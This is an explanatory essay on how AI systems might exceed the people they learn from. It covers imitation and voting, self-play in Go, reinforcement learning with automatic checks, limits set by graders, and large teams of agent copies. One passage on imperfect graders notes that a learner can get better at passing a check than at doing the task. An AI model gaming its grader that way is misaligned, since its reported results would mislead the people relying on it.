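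Learning from human text can produce methods that aren't human. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the inference that a system trained to predict words can't do anything more. It compares this to saying that people only ever think about reproduction because evolution selected them for it. The essay describes how researchers at Anthropic studied the way Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents features such as its position in the line as spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Presumably Claude didn't copy this from anything a person wrote. An unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a better one, though, and people can also find the end of a line.

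### How a model can outperform everyone it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, made the question precise enough to prove things about it. Suppose that $k$ experts produced the training data, where an "expert" is simply anyone who supplied examples, however weak. On question $x$, expert $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Every answer has a score, and $R(f)$ is the average score of someone who answers according to $f$. A model $\hat f$ achieves transcendence if it scores higher than the best of the experts:

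$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

Their first result is that a perfect imitator can't do this. The prediction error is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do, so with unlimited data the best model is the average of the experts:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

The average score of such a mixture is the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be higher than its largest member:

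$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

If three chess players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that faithfully imitates all three finds it 60% of the time. The argument that learning from human text caps a model at human level is correct for a model like this. The cap is even lower than the argument's defenders suggest, because the model only matches the average expert.

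The proof relies on two assumptions. The experts must all be equally likely to answer each question, and the model must give each answer as often as they do. In practice, developers routinely break the second assumption by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. A common version with temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

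$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose every expert plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model trained to imitate them also plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 73%, and at 0.1 to more than 99.99%. A low temperature works like a vote, because the model almost always picks the most common move. The experts' mistakes are spread over six moves, so the best move is the most common one, and the model plays almost perfectly even though each expert is right only 40% of the time.

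Now suppose that every expert still plays the best move 40% of the time, but plays the same blunder the other 60%. The blunder is then the most common move, so a model at a very low temperature plays it every time, and its success rate falls from 40% to zero. Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps only when the most common answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues prove that voting works in two simple cases. The first is a single expert who usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks at random. A model can outperform this expert by leaving out the random picks. The second is a group of specialists, each perfect in one area and guessing at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and twenty possible answers, nine of the specialists are guessing on any given question, but the right answer still wins with a probability of 14.5%, compared with 4.5% for each wrong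 answer.

The researchers then tested the theory on chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games that people had played on the website Lichess. The models were given only text, without a board or the rules. One was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at weak settings.

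With the temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. That is a large improvement for the model that learned from players rated 1000 or less, since a player rated 450 above an opponent can expect to score more than 90% of the points in their games. On average, the low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position. Much of the gain came from a few important positions where it prevented a blunder.

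The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less varied. They found that players' moves in common positions differed less as the maximum rating rose. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The 2000 player presumably knows things about chess that the 1500 player doesn't, and a vote among players who lack that knowledge can't supply it.

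The experiment doesn't match the theory exactly. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so there are usually no earlier moves to count as votes. The model has to recognise that a position resembles others it has seen, which the proof doesn't cover. But the results fit the theory well in the most important respects, since the improvement appeared only at low temperatures and stopped when the players' errors became too similar. Lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia articles.

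A rating of 1500 is still an ordinary amateur level. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their work as evidence about superintelligence, because removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Combining what different people know

*Transcendence* deals mostly with errors that cancel out. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways for a model to outperform its sources, and test all three. They took a network of real facts, such as who was born where, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that a model couldn't already know the answers. They then trained the model on short paragraphs about this fictional world, written by simulated experts who each had some true and some false beliefs.

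The first way, skill denoising, is the vote described above. Each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 give wrong answers that rarely match. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%.

The experts in this test made their errors independently, which real people often don't. Many people who have never looked up the capital of Australia will say Sydney, and adding more of them to the training data doesn't help. Abreu and colleagues therefore study skill selection, in which the model learns mainly from whoever knows the subject. This works if people write more about the subjects they know, so that the experts are no longer equally likely to answer each question.

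Imagine a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of cooking questions, and a cook with the opposite scores. On a test that is half law and half cooking, each of them gets 60%. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, a faithful imitator also gets 60%. But if each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the imitator gets

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84,$$

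or 84%, without any change of temperature. The general condition for two experts $a$ and $b$ is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is how well an expert does on a question and $g$ is how likely it is that text about that question comes from that expert. On average, whoever is better at a question has to be the one who writes more about it. In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

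How well this describes the internet will vary by topic. Almost everyone who writes about the chemistry of rare earth metals is a specialist, but all sorts of people write about diets. A model trained on all of this text should be more reliable on the chemistry than on diets, unless something in the text helps it tell nutritionists from enthusiasts.

The last way is skill generalization, in which no expert knows the answer but several know parts of it. One expert might know which country a woman was born in and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the country where she was born. The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Phrasing the facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step,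 in this case the country's name, it got more than 60%.

A model doesn't automatically combine the facts it has learned, even when the combination would be trivial for a person who knew them both. Writing out the intermediate step helps because it splits a question that nobody could answer into two that someone could. The models tested were small, and larger ones with more training may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on text from every field has also connected those fields.

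In each of these three ways, a model trained by imitation can outperform every individual it learned from. These gains are also consistent with the multiplying view. A well-run committee removes its members' random errors, refers legal questions to its lawyer and combines what different members know. AI can do this across far more fields than any committee. Because no one has time to learn all those fields, it may find connections that no person would, but between things people already knew. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", where a model learns to do something that none of its sources could do even in part. The surpassing view requires imitation or some other kind of training to produce skill discovery, and whether imitation can do so is still an open question.

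Errors that everyone shares are the clearest obstacle. If all the chess players make the same blunder, copying their moves more carefully only makes the model blunder more reliably. But the records of their games also include the results, and a player who makes the blunder will tend to lose. The data therefore contain the information needed to correct the mistake, although a vote over moves doesn't use it. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Decision Transformer, that does use such information. It learns from records labelled with how well each attempt went, which gives it evidence of what works as well as what was tried. Its users can then ask for a better result than any in the records.

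## How learning from results can go past human examples

Decision Transformer learns from existing records. A program can also make its own records by trying things and noting the results, so its examples don't have to come from people. The clearest case is the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of it than the other.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

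Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by imitating people. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time. They then copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people.

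Self-play also gave AlphaGo a way to judge positions. The researchers trained a second network on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, to predict which player would win. In a match, AlphaGo looked ahead along promising sequences of moves and judged the resulting positions using this network and quick simulated games. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

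Human games remained useful for choosing which moves AlphaGo examined. The network trained to imitate them worked better for this than the stronger network trained by self-play. The researchers guess that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to focus on a single best one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games, starting with only the rules and random moves. A single network both suggests moves and estimates who will win. In each position, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 simulated continuations. This search usually finds better moves than the network first suggested, because it examines what could follow each move. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its suggestions closer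 to the moves the search selected and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds even better moves.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger version of Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had a very similar design but, unlike Zero, had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Scientific American reported that Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

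To test how much human examples helped, the team also trained a network of the same design to copy human players. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted only 49.0% after three days, and the larger version 51.3% after 40 days. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first day of training, so some of its departures from expert play must have been improvements. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to favour previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners are taught.

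AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can learn to judge positions better than the best people do, at least in Go. Some of its strength came from fast search, which gives some support to the view that AI multiplies what people can already do. The program had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it simply played the network's first suggestion. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Even so, 3,055 is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0, so the network was already about that strong without search. The search also depended on judgement. The original AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

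Few activities suit this method as well as Go. The rules are exact, so the program can work out what any move leads to without a real board or opponent. Every game has a clear winner, though the team needed a scoring rule that a computer could apply to any final position, because people score a game once it is settled who controls what. Practice games are also quick to play. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day almost 8,000 years.

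### Rewarding a language model for correct answers

When AlphaGo Zero played itself, one side always won, even when both were playing at random. A language model that produced random text would never write a correct proof, so it would have no successes to learn from. Developers therefore start with a model that has already learned from human writing, then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check takes the place of the final score in Go. Besides checks based on answers, tests and proofs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions checks based on constraints or a simulator's score.

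Suppose the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes eight solutions, and a program gives solution $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training then makes the text of the right solutions more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The cycle repeats over thousands of problems.

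If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model doesn't change. This happens even if one solution was nearly right and another was nonsense, because both get the same reward. The same thing happens if all eight are right, so the model learns nothing from problems that are far too hard or far too easy for it.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs. Their small language models played text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a locked chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. In the relevant puzzles, the hammer is the better choice once the key has failed twice. The researchers wrote all nine million training games themselves, so they could control how often a model saw a player switch from key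 to hammer.

When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions, the model usually learned it through reinforcement learning, at least when the attempts came in small groups. When the switch appeared in one of every 232 decisions or less often, the model didn't learn it in any of 90 training runs. Because the key usually works, training kept rewarding it, and the model's already small tendency to try the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half.

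The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch tools was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. One run in ten learned the switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. When the researchers gave the one-in-232 case four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The case had seemed hopeless only because the runs had too little training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports something similar in larger models, where a long stretch with almost no progress ends in an abrupt jump.

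More practice isn't always enough. If a solution needs 20 unusual choices in a row and the model makes each of them 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, more than any developer could run. A problem that the model always fails contributes nothing to training, but the model may still learn to solve it by practising on easier ones. In nearly every run of the puzzle experiment, the model learned to switch tools for all nine of the rules tested or for none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its tendency to switch on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

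### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 2.5%. Comparing how a model does with many attempts at each problem before and after training therefore helps to distinguish problems it could already solve occasionally from problems that were practically out of its reach.

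In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for several open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They tested them on mathematics, programming and problems with images, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts. With one attempt, the models that had been through reinforcement learning were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they had started from caught up and then overtook them. The figures for one 7-billion-parameter model on new competition problems are typical:

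| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lucky guesses can't explain much of the base model's success. The researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest questions it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. In a 30-question competition, a trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model could solve.

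Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit of a model's reasoning, and that reinforcement learning only makes it more efficient within that limit. They suggest that the knowledge a language model starts with makes successes possible but also holds training back. An attempt that departs far from what the model usually writes is almost always nonsense, so training keeps pushing it back towards what it already did. If this is right in general, it is a strong argument that AI will multiply what people can already do, because human text would limit the base model, which would in turn limit everything afterwards.

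Some of the evidence that base models overtake their trained versions is weaker than it looked. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. At the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. These limits distort the comparison because base models tend to ramble. At the tightest limit, one base model was cut off in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. With much higher limits and 1,060 new problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base models at large $k$, but two with 7 billion did not.

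Where the loss was real, Yang traced it to a few problems. For example, the base model solved each of two competition questions in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training made hard problems easier, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. This is an unusual limit, because the same training greatly improved results on other problems that had been equally hard.

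Other replies present cases where training seems to have added something. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that modest gains at each step of a long problem compound into a large gain overall. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it gets all five right with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%, which is about 70 times higher.

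They tested this on invented systems of algebra that no model could have read about. In one, the model combined the rotor settings of a simplified Enigma machine. They trained models on 12,800 single-step problems and tested them on 800 that required two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterwards, and the model solved those about 60% of the time on average.

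That is an impressive gain in reliability, but 128 failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem was out of reach. By the formula above, a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Many of these problems may have been within the base models' reach by Yue and colleagues' generous standard.

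*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems that a model fails on every attempt. The researchers gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then chose ten problems it could solve near that limit and ten that were just too hard, trained it on solutions written by a teacher model, and applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models.

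The share of test problems that the models solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, 226 became solvable. However, failures fell only to 350, so the models must have become unable to solve 38 cases that they could solve before.

This is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who found that a model can go beyond its base by studying a stronger model's solutions. It also shows that a few dozen solutions can be enough. But a teacher can't write out a solution it doesn't have, so this method won't help with a problem that no person or model has solved.

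A stronger counterexample would have no teacher. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Its training text showed only one replacement at a time. They also limited the length of its answers, so that this method would not fit on harder problems. They rewarded the model only for reaching the right letter.

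At the two hardest levels, the base model failed all 32 problems even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several replacements into one. For example, since "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could go straight from "bae" to "a". A similar experiment on simplifying logic circuits, using the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B, gave the same kind of result.

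Nobody had shown the model these merged steps, so it had gone beyond its examples, though each merged step still combines steps it knew. This is much like the chunking that helps people do mathematics. Someone who calls it mere recombination would have to say the same about a lot of human discovery.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more common. If it knows the steps but hardly ever combines them, training may teach it to do so, provided it occasionally succeeds. If it lacks some of the steps, it usually needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that could reliably carry out every step still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution, but a modest number of worked examples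 fixed this.

This explains most of the conflicting results. Researchers still dispute how far the process can go when it is repeated, with each new combination serving as a step in the next. These studies can't settle that, because their models had at most 32 billion parameters and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps, which is tiny by the standards of leading developers. The idea of a fixed base-model limit is also problematic because, as Yue and colleagues concede, even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Finding a solution once in a billion tries is not an ability in any ordinary sense, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" is meaningful only for some practical number of attempts.

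### Training on a model's own output

AlphaGo Zero trained only on games it played against itself, but training language models on model-written text can go badly wrong. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the text became repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data.

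Sampling is part of the reason that models trained on earlier models' output lose rare facts. Suppose that 1% of a model's documents mention some obscure fact, and that the next model learns from 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, in which case the fact is permanently lost. Larger samples slow the loss but can't reverse it. Mistakes also accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's errors as if they were facts.

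A reliable check helps a model greatly because it adds information the model didn't have. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of problems correctly. If it learns to imitate all its answers, it will still be right at most 20% of the time. But if a program first removes the wrong answers, the model imitates only the correct ones and should improve. In AlphaGo Zero, the new information came from the rules of Go, which determined who had won each game, and from the search, which found better moves than the network had suggested.

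Abdulsalam and colleagues tried this filtering on their letter puzzles. It improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first but then levelled off. The filter checked only the final letter, so it kept some solutions that reached the right letter through invalid steps, and the model learned those steps too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. If an invalid step appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, training makes the model less likely to repeat it.

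David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the general case for learning this way in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, AI has learned nearly all it can from human data, which can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They want AI systems to learn from long interaction with the world, with rewards based on measurable consequences such as exam results or a person's resting heart rate. Yue and colleagues also suggest such interaction as a possible way past the limits they found, since the models they studied answered each problem once and couldn't revise their work in response to feedback.

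Silver and Sutton are right that new knowledge can't come only from human records, since people didn't get their knowledge that way either. The practical difficulty is getting enough experience. A computer can play millions of games of Go in a few days, but a trial of a new crop takes a season, and nobody can run millions of those trials.

### How far a learner can outrun its grader

When a system learns from results, its examples no longer limit it, but the grader that checks its answers might. The grader can be far less capable than the learner as long as checking an answer is easier than producing one, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than factoring 8051. The difference in difficulty grows quickly with the length of the problem. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible options at each. There are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, but checking a finished proof means checking only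 20 steps.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. Measuring a salesman's route is easy, but showing that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding the best one. A program may pass every test and still have a security flaw. In such cases the grader checks something close to the goal, so a learner may get better at passing the check than at doing the task.

A small error rate also matters much more on hard problems. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability $p$, the share of accepted answers that are really right is

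$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)f}.$$

With $f$ at 1%, a model that is right 20% of the time gets accepted answers that are 96% right. If it is right 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are right. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% are, so training mainly reinforces mistakes that the grader can't detect, and the problem grows as training continues. A grader that works well on ordinary problems can therefore be useless on the ones that would take a learner beyond human ability.

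Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers use people's ratings or, more often, a model trained to predict them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts these learned reward models with fixed checks of whether an answer is correct. Whether human judgement limits the learner depends on whether people judge its choices or the results. Go players who rated moves by whether a professional would play them would have preferred the network trained on human games, but that network lost. Silver and Sutton make the same objection to raters who judge an AI's proposal without seeing what happens when someone carries it out. Such raters will mark down any idea whose merit they can't see. But a beginner can see who won a game without knowing why a move was good, and a patient can tell whether a headache has gone without knowing any chemistry.

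A system can still surpass human ability when a model does the grading. AlphaGo Zero used a network to estimate who was winning, and those estimates guided every search. They kept improving beyond human level because training corrected them against the results of finished games. A reward model that learns only from human ratings has no comparable correction when the raters are wrong.

Proof-checking software comes closest to the referee in Go. It checks that each step follows from the ones before, however strange the proof, so it works just as well for a learner far beyond any mathematician. It helped make the AI proofs of 2026 possible. But it can't judge whether a theorem was worth proving. For an AI to learn which theorems are worth proving, the reward will have to come from people's judgement or from what other mathematicians later do with the result.

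## What speed, copies and breadth add to human-level ability

Even if no training method ever takes AI past the best person in any field, a developer could still have one AI system that matched the best physicist, tax lawyer and programmer and worked several times faster than any of them. The developer could also run as many copies of it as its computers could support.

A developer could run many copies of a model it had trained, because training takes far more hardware than running one copy. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running the model takes about two. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* assumes four, to get a rough lower bound on the number of copies. At that rate, in the time training took, the same chips could produce one and a half times as many tokens as the training text contained.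 If a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, its chips could then produce 450 billion tokens a day. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, equates 130 billion tokens with 4,000 years of one person thinking as a full-time job, or about 130,000 tokens per working day. The developer's chips could therefore do as much thinking as about 3.5 million people, which would matter for control even if none of the copies exceeded human ability.

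Copying a model also copies its skills, so improvements can spread quickly. If further training on one hospital's scans makes the model better at spotting tumours, every copy can have the improvement the next day. But whatever a copy works out during a task stays in its own notes until the other copies read them or the developer uses them in training.

Breadth saves time too. *A Research Agent for All Biology*, an article about an AI agent called Biomni, says that most scientists have deep expertise only in their own specialty, while Biomni's skills span all of biology. A geneticist who needs a statistician has to find one, explain the problem and wait for an answer, while an agent that is expert in both fields can keep working.

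### The limit on parallel work

Millions of copies won't finish a project millions of times sooner, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose that a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence and that $N$ workers divide the rest perfectly. Computer scientists call the resulting limit Amdahl's law:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/N}.$$

If 10% of a project has to be done in sequence, ten copies of an AI can finish it 5.3 times as fast as one copy, 100 copies 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 copies 9.9 times as fast. Adding more copies can never make the project go more than ten times as fast.

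Speed doesn't run into this limit, because a faster worker also finishes the sequential part sooner. If each of the 1,000 copies works ten times faster than a person, the project goes about 99 times as fast as it would with one person. This assumes the sequential part is all thinking. If half of it is waiting for cells to grow in a dish, the project goes only about 18 times as fast.

Real projects rarely divide into one sequential part and one parallel part. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on. The task takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, however many agents work on it. Chai rates the agents by the share of steps they finish and by the best result among those steps. A company updating 10,000 files cares about the share finished, while a company looking for a new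 drug mostly cares about the best result.

### How teams of agents perform

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, told Patel that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for a response. Running many agents at once fits more thinking into the time available. Brown says this is less efficient than using one agent because no single agent has all the context. He also says there isn't yet very good science on teams this large.

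Patel's figure of 4,000 years of human thinking comes from this run, and he was surprised that dividing the work among so many agents didn't do more harm. But the agents did very little of that thinking in sequence. Each produced about 13 million tokens on average, which by Patel's conversion is roughly five months of one person's work. An agent could build on another's result only once that result existed, so at the average pace, no chain of reasoning in those 88 hours could have been much longer than five months of human thought. Evidently the problem was very easy to divide. The agents also ran on an unreleased model, so some of the success may be due to the model's greater ability rather than the number of agents.

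The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well, according to Clark's *Import AI 475* (2026). Because they worked at the same time, they could theoretically finish in half the time. He also estimated that using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. If the same ratio held up to 10,000 agents, the Navier–Stokes run would have been worth 81 to 625 times the work of one of its agents, or roughly 30 to 250 years of a person's thinking instead of 4,000. This extends the estimate a long way, but it gives an idea of how much efficiency a large team might lose.

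The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may even stop. He also points out that when OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, and it doesn't show whether the experiments were better chosen. Ord and Naam could both be right, because if a slightly harder problem takes many times more thinking, even an efficient team won't be able to solve much harder problems.

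Teams of agents can also do worse than one agent. *Stop Blindly Building AI Swarms* summarises a study in which every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depended on the last. The article's advice was for 2025, and teams have improved a lot since then.

Better organisation explains some of the improvement. *Cursor Agent Swarms* compares two versions of a programming team that used the same model for the same task. The older version saved changes 68,000 times and had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes. The reorganised version saved changes 1,000 times and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts, so it seems to have avoided conflicts mainly by making far fewer changes.

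In the new arrangement, planners divide the work and never write code, while each worker concentrates on one narrow piece. Cursor, the company that built the team, suspects that this division of labor helps more than working in parallel does. A single agent on a long job tends to lose track of the overall plan or do worse on the details. If Cursor is right, a team of agents can handle a job too big for any one of them, much as a company can.

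Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, writes that he had expected people to design such teams carefully, as they design companies, but that models have learned to organise the work themselves. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is more cautious, describing these systems as hard to get working and warning that communication between agents doesn't automatically improve their performance.

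### Why copies are less than a crowd

A thousand copies of one model are less useful than a thousand different people of the same ability, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. They all learned from the same text through the same training. People with different teachers and careers are more likely to catch each other's errors.

Suppose that $N$ copies each estimate some quantity, such as the cost of a bridge, and that all the estimates are equally accurate on average. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two copies' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of all the estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

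$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1 - \rho)/N}.$$

This is the same formula as Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the sequential share. A thousand copies are worth about 9.9 independent estimators if the correlation is 0.1, and slightly less than two if it is 0.5.

The correlation between copies' errors will vary from task to task. Sampling at a higher temperature makes their random errors differ, but it does much less to correct a falsehood they all learned. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, asking it a thousand times will mostly produce the same wrong dose. Using several different models should help, though less than it might seem, since most learned from much of the same text.

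New information can help an AI agent more than another opinion from a copy of itself. In an article on agents in biology, Anthropic lists mistakes that agents can make with genetic data, such as treating a partial genome as a complete one. Agents were unreliable at fetching virus sequences until a different kind of tool raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. More copies of the same agents would probably have repeated many of the original errors.

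### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a large team of agents had made a discovery in biology. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The company's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions used 215.6 million tokens, or between six and seven years of a person's thinking by Patel's conversion. The agents found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent the scientists 19 reports.

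The discovery came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

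In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNA molecules. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

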